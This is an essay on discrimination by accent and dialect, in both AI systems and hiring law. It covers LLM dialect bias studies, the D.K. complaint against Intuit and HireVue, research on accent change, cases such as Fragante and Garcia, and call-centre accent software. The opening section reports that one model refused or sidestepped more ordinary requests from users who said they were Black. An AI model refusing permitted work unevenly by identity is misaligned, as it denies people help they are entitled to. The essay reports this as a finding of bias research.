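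In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how two newer models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, responded to a user's stated identity and to his dialect. They asked each model to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he did not describe himself but wrote the request in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

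Users who said they were Black or Singaporean got answers slightly further from the Wikipedia text that the researchers used as a reference. This gap was smaller or absent for users who wrote in dialect, who also got blunter answers. When asking about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., users who said they were Black or Singaporean were told vaguely of "legal trouble", while users who wrote in dialect were told of a corruption conviction and prison. One of the models also refused or sidestepped more requests from users who said they were Black than from those who said they were white, but rarely did so when the request was in dialect.

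Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses safeguards that react to explicit labels. This may be partly right, but models also rarely refused requests in standard English with no biography, so much of the difference may come from leaving out the biography. The researchers wrote only one dialect version of the request for each group and warn that it may not resemble natural speech.

The study measured how well a model serves someone who writes in dialect, while the matched guise experiments by Hofmann and colleagues measured what a model concludes about that person. The newer results do not show that the prejudice found in the earlier experiments has gone. A chatbot could give a Black applicant excellent advice on her CV and still rate her below a white applicant when an employer asks it to compare them.

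There are reasons to expect some of this bias to persist. Haq and Saldías cite research finding that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it. They also cite a study in which reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored the standard English version higher. If these findings hold, training on feedback could teach a model to avoid the dialect as well as insults.

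Systems that process recordings directly, without a separate transcript, can both misrecognize speakers' words and penalize their accents. University of Washington researchers found lower scores for Chinese and Nigerian speakers even when everyone read the same script, so differences in content couldn't explain the gap. But a low score alone doesn't show which problem caused it.

### D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue

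The case of D.K., the Deaf and Indigenous woman who did not get a manager's job at Intuit, shows how hard either problem is to trace. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Public Justice and others filed her complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had already had trouble with speech recognition at Intuit, where she began helping customers with tax returns by phone in late 2019. Customers rated her highly, but software that checked whether staff followed their scripts gave her low marks. She and her manager worked out that the software was failing to recognise words she had said. Instead of correcting the measure, Intuit moved her to text chat. She later became a team lead, supporting about 400 colleagues, and earned a bonus every year.

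In 2023, she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The next year, her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, and Intuit told her to complete a HireVue interview. She asked for a human captioner because some of the spoken instructions and questions had no subtitles. The complaint alleges that Intuit did not provide one. After rejecting her, the company sent feedback on her communication style, including advice to "practice active listening".

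The ACLU describes three steps at which HireVue's technology could have gone wrong. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, a language model interprets the text, and another program scores it against the skills the job requires. The complaint cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got, on average, half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. A transcription error would carry through to the score, and the language model could add further bias.

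Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint wrongly assumed Intuit had used an AI-based HireVue assessment, and Intuit said it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations.

If Friedman is right, the three-step account does not explain D.K.'s rejection, however badly such systems perform in general. The complaint's claims on this point are cautious, and most are about what the technology "can" do or is "likely" to do. Only the companies' records could show whether software transcribed or scored her answers. Other parts of the complaint would be unaffected. The missing captions would have put her at a disadvantage even if a human watched the whole video, and the problem with the script-checking software did not involve HireVue.

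The complaint treats D.K.'s accent as part of her deafness and invokes the Americans with Disabilities Act along with Title VII and Colorado law, so it also does not depend on whether she could change her accent. An applicant with a Nigerian accent could face the same transcription errors but could not ask for help on the ground of disability.

No decision on the complaint appears to be public. Public Justice's case summary, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, lists no outcome, and the federal commission keeps such complaints confidential. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the commission told its offices in September 2025 to close all investigations of disparate impact, the American legal term for indirect discrimination, by the end of the month. People whose complaints rested only on that theory received letters allowing them to sue on their own. The order does not bind Colorado,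 and it may not have ended D.K.'s federal case, because she also alleges that Intuit failed to accommodate her disability.

The ACLU (2026) has since filed a complaint in California against another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence that may screen out autistic people, but it also raises the concern that AI video interviews work less well for people with accents.

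## How far can people change the way they speak, and should they have to?

Even with better software, we would still have to decide what employers may ask of people's speech. Software could convey a Nigerian applicant's words perfectly, and the employer might still tell her to soften her accent. Whether that request is fair depends partly on how much she could change her accent.

Speech can differ from the local standard in several ways. A speaker with a foreign accent carries the sounds and rhythm of a first language into a later one. A regional accent, such as that of New York or Toulouse, comes from growing up with a language in a particular place. Dialects also differ in grammar and vocabulary, which an adult can learn partly from books. Deafness, a stroke or a stammer can affect speech too, and the obstacle to changing it may then be the person's hearing or muscle control.

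The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, which represents speech therapists, stresses in *Accent Modification* that an accent is not a disorder and that lessons to change one are elective. Therapy for disordered speech has limits. *Intervention for Residual Speech Errors in Adolescents and Adults* (Shields and Hopf, 2024) found that traditional therapy reduced some people's errors but did not fully remove them.

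### Foreign accents and age of arrival

Much of what researchers know about foreign accents comes from studies of immigrants who arrived at different ages. Flege, Yeni-Komshian and Liu (1999), in *Age Constraints on Second-Language Acquisition*, studied 240 Korean speakers who had moved to the United States between the ages of 1 and 23 and had lived there for 15 years on average. Each repeated sentences such as "It is fun to play chess with a rook". Ten American listeners rated the recordings from 1 (very strong accent) to 9 (no accent).

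The later people had arrived, the stronger their accents were. The ratings fell gradually, without the sharp drop that some linguists had expected at 12 or 15, when a "critical period" for learning languages supposedly ends. Even the group that had arrived at about 3 scored a little below native speakers. Only 18 of the 240, or 7.5%, scored within the native speakers' normal range for accent, whereas 76 did on a grammar test.

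Age of arrival also predicted grammar scores, but that effect faded when Flege and colleagues compared people with similar schooling and similar use of English. The effect on accent remained. Adults who study and use a new language may therefore catch up in grammar more fully than in pronunciation.

The 7.5% shows that people usually still have an accent after 15 years of daily life in a new country. It doesn't show how often people who try to lose an accent succeed, because nobody asked the participants to try. *Revisiting the role of age in second language speech acquisition*, a later study of 100 Korean learners of English, found that age of arrival in Canada predicted how well they heard and produced two English vowels, but only up to an age somewhere between 17 and 25. Arriving later than that made no clear difference.

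Children do not choose when their parents emigrate, so a person who arrived at 14 and still has an accent at 40 is hardly responsible for it. A nurse who left Manila at 30 did choose to move, but it would be odd to say that by moving she agreed to lose promotions because of her accent.

### What training achieves

*What Characterizes Comprehensible and Native-like Pronunciation Among English-as-a-Second-Language Speakers?* (Saito, 2021) combined 17 studies in which a total of 290 learners took pronunciation lessons. Listeners rated how easy the learners were to understand and how native they sounded, before and after the lessons. Ease of understanding improved by 0.61 standard deviations and accent by 0.28. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a learner who started in the middle of the group would rise to about the 73rd percentile for ease of understanding but only the 61st for accent.

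Lessons on individual consonants and vowels barely changed how native the learners sounded, although listeners judge accent mainly by those sounds. Practice in speaking fluently helped more. Only 5 of the 17 studies had a comparison group without lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice or from ordinary practice.

*Effects of Second Language Pronunciation Teaching Revisited* (Saito and Plonsky, 2019), an earlier review of 77 studies, found that lessons worked best on particular features in careful, controlled speech. It was much less clear whether listeners noticed any overall improvement when learners spoke spontaneously, as they must in a job interview.

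ASHA tells therapists that it isn't realistic to expect clients to sound like native speakers, and that clients don't need to. It distinguishes three things people often confuse. Accentedness is how far speech differs from that of the listener's community, comprehensibility is how much effort a listener needs to understand it, and intelligibility is how much the listener understands.

Across 49 reports published between 1995 and 2023, accentedness correlated strongly with comprehensibility (0.75) but much less with intelligibility (0.32). Accent therefore accounts for only about a tenth (0.32 squared) of the variation in how much listeners understand, and many people with strong accents are perfectly intelligible.

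### Changing a regional accent or switching dialects

Regional accents can shift in adulthood without lessons. Jonathan Harrington and colleagues (2000) compared Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts from the 1950s and the 1980s and found that her vowels had moved towards those of younger speakers in the south of England. Actors learn new accents deliberately, but keeping one up for a two-hour scripted performance is easier than keeping it up throughout a working life.

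Many people keep their first dialect and add a second one, which they use at work or with strangers. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten Black adults in the United States said they at least sometimes felt the need to change how they expressed themselves around people of other races. About a third of white adults said the same.

Switching can benefit the speaker. Courtney McCluney and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge Black employees who did or did not adjust their speech, hairstyle and name to white norms. Both Black and white participants thought those who adjusted were more professional. Telling a young Black lawyer to switch may therefore be good advice, even if the lawyer should not have to follow it.

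Switching dialects takes effort in every conversation, unlike moving house, which is done once. The speaker has to monitor her grammar and vowels while also thinking about what to say, and she may slip when she is tired or angry. Each slip can reveal the dialect she was covering, which puts her in a similar position to someone hiding a trait. Friends may also accuse her of putting on airs or of denying where she comes from. The effort may be slight for a speaker who has used both dialects since childhood, so the same demand can be much harder on one person than on another.

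### Rubin's experiment with two photographs

Even a complete change of accent may not satisfy listeners who judge by appearance. In an experiment published in 1992, Donald Rubin played American undergraduates a recording by a native speaker of American English. While they listened, some saw a photograph of a white woman and others saw one of an Asian woman whom judges had rated equally attractive. Although everyone heard the same voice, those who saw the Asian woman reported a stronger foreign accent and did worse on a test of what the speaker had said.

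The phenomenon is now known as reverse linguistic stereotyping. The listener decides who the speaker is and then hears an accent to match, reversing the usual process of inferring things about a speaker from their accent. Rubin, in *Prejudice in Accent Perception*, later described what can depend on such impressions, including a witness's credibility in court and a foreign doctor's licence to practise in the United States.

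Later experiments have supported only part of this. In one, listeners rated how accented single words sounded, with each word pronounced partway between American and Chinese-accented English. At first they rated the words as more accented when they saw a photograph of an Asian face. The pattern reversed when they repeated the task with the other face, which suggests that they were adjusting their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. The effect largely disappeared when videos of a woman speaking replaced the photographs. A further test found that the face changed only how listeners interpreted what they heard, not what they heard.

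WashU's *Color-blind conversations* reports that Drew McLaughlin and Kristin Van Engen asked 640 white American adults to write down snippets of English spoken with an Arabic or Mandarin accent while looking at a picture of a white, East Asian or Middle Eastern woman, or at a silhouette. The picture made almost no difference to how much they understood. But all of the recordings had a foreign accent, so the experiment did not repeat Rubin's pairing of an Asian face with the voice of a native speaker of American English.

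That pairing may matter because listeners expect a voice to match a face. In one study, Canadian-accented speech in background noise became harder to recognise when listeners saw photographs of the Chinese Canadians who had recorded it. In another, listeners recognised Mandarin-accented speech more easily when they saw an East Asian face than when they saw a white one. If expectations are the cause, an Asian American could sometimes be at a disadvantage because she speaks with a standard accent.

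The evidence is mixed on whether a speaker's face affects how well listeners understand them. There is better evidence that it can affect what listeners say about the speaker, and an interviewer's written opinion is enough to keep someone from getting a job.

### What interviewers react to

Interviewers mark people down for their accents. *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments with a total of 7,596 participants. Interviewees with standard accents scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those with non-standard accents. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average interviewee with a non-standard accent at about the 32nd percentile of those with standard accents.

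If interviewers were worried about communication, the gap should shrink when a candidate is easy to understand and grow when the job involves a lot of talking. Maindidze and colleagues found no significant effect of either. The best predictor of the gap was a stereotype that people with such accents are less competent. The psychologist Jessica Spence and her colleagues reached a similar result from 27 studies in six countries, as she explained for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Hiring decisions were related to candidates' perceived social status but not to how easy they were to understand.

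These averages may not apply well to people who are very hard to understand, since few researchers would choose recordings that participants could not follow. But they suggest that training people to be easier to understand could leave most of the bias in place. For example, Roessel and Schoel (2019) found that candidates with strong accents got worse ratings whether their arguments were good or bad.

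Reviewers disagree about regional speech. Spence found strong prejudice against foreign accents but none between regional ones, though her example was American and British English, two high-status accents. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) reports the results of a German team that included regional dialects and the speech of ethnic minorities. Applicants who spoke these varieties seemed less competent and less hireable, even when their answers had the same content. The team found no evidence that personnel professionals were less biased than other people.

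### Matsuda's case for protecting accent

In 1981, Manuel Fragante, an immigrant from the Philippines, applied for a clerk's job at Honolulu's motor vehicle licensing office. He scored highest of the 721 people who took the written test. The clerk would have to answer questions from the public at a counter and by telephone, so two staff members interviewed him for about 15 minutes. They had trouble with his accent, and the city hired other people.

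In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court ruled for the city. The judges held that an employer may reject someone for an accent only if it "interferes materially with job performance", and that courts should examine such claims closely. But they accepted the interviewers' impression. The trial judge had found that the interview lacked clear standards and the rating sheet was inadequate, but treated these faults as irrelevant.

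The legal scholar Mari Matsuda made this case central to *Voices of America* (1991). She argued that courts announced a strict rule and then deferred to employers. To her, an accent carries the history of where a person has lived and whom she learned to speak from. Everyone has one, but people tend to hear the speech of the powerful as having no accent at all. She proposed that judges ask four questions:

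1. How much spoken communication does the job require?
2. Did the employer evaluate the candidate's speech fairly?
3. Can the relevant listeners understand the candidate, leaving out those who are prejudiced?
4. What reasonable adjustments would solve any remaining problem?

Fragante's claim looks much stronger under these questions. The job required clear speech, but a short interview without proper criteria was a poor way to measure it. Nobody tested whether the people of Honolulu, many of whom hear Filipino accents every day, could understand him. None of the four questions is about whether he could have changed his accent.

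In another of Matsuda's cases, James Kahakua, a weather forecaster in Hawaii, wanted a post that included reading forecasts on the radio. He spoke with a local accent influenced by Hawaiian Creole, and the job went to someone who sounded like a mainland American. The trial judge reasoned that nothing about Kahakua's race or physiology prevented him from using standard pronunciation. This strict view of immutability allowed the judge to avoid asking whether people in Hawaii could understand a forecast in a Hawaiian accent.

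### Language as the target and language as a trigger

Matsuda wrote about national origin, but speech can attract prejudice for other reasons. *The complexities of linguistic discrimination* (Drożdżowicz and Peled, 2024) defines linguistic discrimination broadly as unfair treatment of a person based on language. The language itself may be the target, as when a government bans a minority's language from schools, or it may only trigger hostility to something else, such as race, class or place of origin.

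These two forms call for different remedies. If an interviewer looks down on Jamaicans, an applicant who loses her Jamaican accent may still be at a disadvantage when he sees from her CV that she is Jamaican. If he only dislikes the sound of the accent, changing it would remove the disadvantage, but if she kept it, he would be rejecting a good applicant over something close to a matter of taste.

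Drożdżowicz and Peled add that much of this discrimination comes from attitudes people don't know they have. They therefore want researchers to use testimony from the people it harms as well as tests of bias. Testimony can reveal effects that hiring statistics don't measure. Queen's University's *Accent Discrimination in Higher Education* describes a 2017 survey of 128 educators, 32 of whom said they had an accent. Among those 32, 93% reported stress because of other people's reactions to their accent, and 29% felt they had lost work, services or opportunities. The group was small, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

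The university's guide argues that listeners should do more of the adapting. This seems practical. Listeners who know an accent tend to judge it more leniently, and Van Engen suspects that experience with many accents also makes people better at understanding unfamiliar ones. Roessel and Schoel found an intervention that reduced bias against accented candidates. Employers can also use structured interviews with set questions about the job, as the German researchers recommend. Training 5 interviewers once would be cheaper than sending 500 applicants on pronunciation courses, and the applicants would not have to change the way they speak.

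### The case for asking people to change

Some jobs require speech that others can understand. A pilot who misunderstands a controller may crash, and a patient who mishears a dose may take the wrong one. Listeners also have interests, since a customer with poor hearing is burdened if she has to ask an agent to repeat everything, even if she has no prejudice.

Defenders of such requirements can add that speech, unlike age, can be changed through teaching. Saito's learners became easier to understand. An employer who asks for clearer speech is asking for a skill, much as they might ask for better spelling, and the skill is useful outside work too. A law that treated every comment on pronunciation as discrimination could also make managers afraid to give helpful advice.

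These are good reasons to require intelligible speech, but not to require a native accent. International rules for pilots and air traffic controllers set about the right standard. They allow pronunciation influenced by a first language or region, provided it only sometimes makes the speaker harder to understand. If a foreign accent is acceptable in people who guide aircraft, a hotel will struggle to justify prohibiting one in a receptionist.

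The argument that speech can be taught is also strongest when an employer needs clear speech rather than a native accent, because training helps people to be understood more than it helps them to sound native. Many applicants can learn to speak clearly enough, but most adults cannot lose their accent, and the work seldom requires them to.

### Bilingual workers and accent laws

Bilingual people seem to have an easier choice, and a court counted this against Hector Garcia, an American of Mexican descent. He worked as a salesman for a lumber company in Brownsville, Texas, which allowed staff to speak Spanish only with Spanish-speaking customers. The company fired him in 1975 after he answered a colleague's question in Spanish.

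In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a federal appeals court ruled for the company because Garcia could easily have complied with its language rule. The judges reasoned that a bilingual person's language at any moment is "by definition a matter of choice", but accepted that language might be immutable for someone who spoke only one or who found a second one difficult.

The judges gave too little weight to how bilingual people speak. A bilingual speaker may change languages mid-sentence without deciding to, and Garcia said he found the rule hard to follow because Spanish was his main language. Oddly, the judges' reasoning also left the worker who had learned English best with the weakest protection. The company gave reasons for its rule, such as helping supervisors who did not speak Spanish oversee their staff. A court could have asked whether these reasons justified a rule covering a brief exchange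 between two colleagues who both spoke Spanish.

Later in 1980, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued guidelines that define national origin discrimination to include treatment based on a group's linguistic characteristics. American law thus protects accent mainly through national origin. Similarly, according to Queen's University, Ontario's human rights code does not list accent, but rejecting someone for an accent can amount to discrimination based on ancestry, ethnic origin or place of origin.

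This approach helps a Filipino clerk more than a native speaker with a rural or working-class accent. France considered a law that would have covered both. Its penal code already protected people's ability to express themselves in a language other than French, and in 2020 the deputy Christophe Euzet proposed adding accent to the list of protected grounds. Offenders would have faced up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000. The National Assembly passed the bill 98 to 3 that November and sent it to the Senate, but it did not become law.

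Jean Lassalle, a deputy with a strong south-western accent, opposed the bill and said he was not asking for charity. His objection shows that some people with a stigmatised accent do not want the law to treat it as a vulnerability. But a ban would not have forced him to complain, and a politician with a secure seat has less to fear from an interviewer than a young journalist applying to a radio station in Paris.

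### Software that changes an accent during a call

The American company Sanas sells call centres software that changes an agent's accent as she speaks, with a delay of a fraction of a second. It is designed to keep the character of her voice. Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres for other businesses, said in early 2025 that it was using the software with English-speaking staff in India. It had also invested in Sanas.

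Both companies say that customers are more satisfied and calls are shorter, but they profit from the product, and independent evidence is scarce, especially on whether agents earn more, feel less strain or suffer less abuse. Some agents may well welcome the program. A worker whom customers insult several times a day because she sounds Indian might rather have a program change her accent than spend her evenings practising an American one.

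The software seems to weaken the claim to protection, because it lets agents change their accents on the telephone with almost no difficulty. By the earlier calculation, their burden would then be almost nothing, but that calculation left out the insult of being asked to change. Judge Norris's point that a painless way to change skin colour would not excuse racial discrimination also applies here. Agents with Indian accents would avoid customers' prejudice only as long as customers did not know who was speaking.

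Much of the burden would also move elsewhere. The software works on a headset that the employer controls, so the agent still has her own accent at a job interview, a landlord's office or a meeting with her manager. If agents refuse to use it, managers may blame them for every complaint. If the software mispronounces a customer's name or drops a word, the agent has to deal with the annoyance, perhaps without knowing what the customer heard.

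Customers who often hear Indian accents will probably also get better at understanding them, but the software removes that practice. Agents at companies without it could then face callers who are less patient and less able to follow them. A cheap fix for each employer might therefore put everyone whose accent is not altered at a greater disadvantage.

The software is easier to justify when a customer truly cannot understand an agent. A caller with hearing loss might want a version that slows speech down or sharpens its consonants, and she could switch it on herself. This would help her understand the agent without requiring the agent to pass as someone else.

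### A call centre's "clarity" score

Suppose a call centre in Manchester uses software to score each applicant's recorded answers from 0 to 100 for "clarity", and rejects anyone who scores below 70. The vendor built the software from customers' ratings of how clear earlier agents had sounded.

The centre later checks the score by playing the recordings to a sample of its customers, without pictures or names, and asking them to write down what they hear. Judging by its records, calls go well if customers get at least 90% of an agent's words right. The results for four invented applicants follow.

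| Applicant | Speech | Words customers get right | Clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngozi | Nigerian accent | 97% | 61 |
| Ian | Local accent, mumbles | 88% | 76 |
| Peter | Local accent, stammer | 96% | 58 |
| Linh | Strong Vietnamese accent | 82% | 54 |

The score accepts only Ian, whereas the transcription test would reject him and accept Ngozi and Peter. Earlier customers' ratings evidently reflected both how well they understood an agent and how much they liked the agent's way of speaking, and the program learned both. The bias that researchers have measured in language models suggests this could happen even if the software transcribed everyone perfectly.

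Under strict immutability, the dispute would be about what the applicants can change. Peter would probably be protected, since he cannot simply stop stammering. Ngozi moved to England at 26, so she is unlikely to ever sound local, but training might raise her score by a few points. Her lawyer would have to argue that it could not raise it by nine points. If she proved very good at imitating accents, she would lose her claim, even though customers already understand almost everything she says.

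Extended immutability would protect Ngozi if giving up her accent meant giving up part of who she is. That is true of many speakers, but she might be glad to lose her accent. Her claim would then depend on how hard it would be to change, and would be no stronger than under the strict test. Linh could make the same appeal to identity, although customers miss almost a fifth of her words. A judge who agreed that both accents deserve protection would still have to decide whether the job justified rejecting either woman.

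If the centre had to justify its score instead, Ngozi and Peter would have the best claims, because it rejected them for something that hardly affects the work. The centre might answer that customers prefer local voices and hang up on other agents. Foran's shopkeeper had the same kind of financial reason for refusing Black staff, and it justifies the centre's refusal no better than his. The centre could test how much of the score reflects preference by running Ngozi's recording through accent-changing software. If her score rose to 80 while customers still got 97% of her words right, the 19-point gain in "clarity" would have nothing to do with how well customers understood her.

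The centre has a real reason to hesitate over Linh, and in her case it matters what she can change. Lessons tend to improve what she lacks, so if a short paid course could bring her from 82% to 90%, rejecting her outright would be hard to defend. If not, the centre might offer her work answering customers by text. It should also check who the customers in its sample were, because people who rarely hear Vietnamese accents may understand less of her speech than the callers she would serve.
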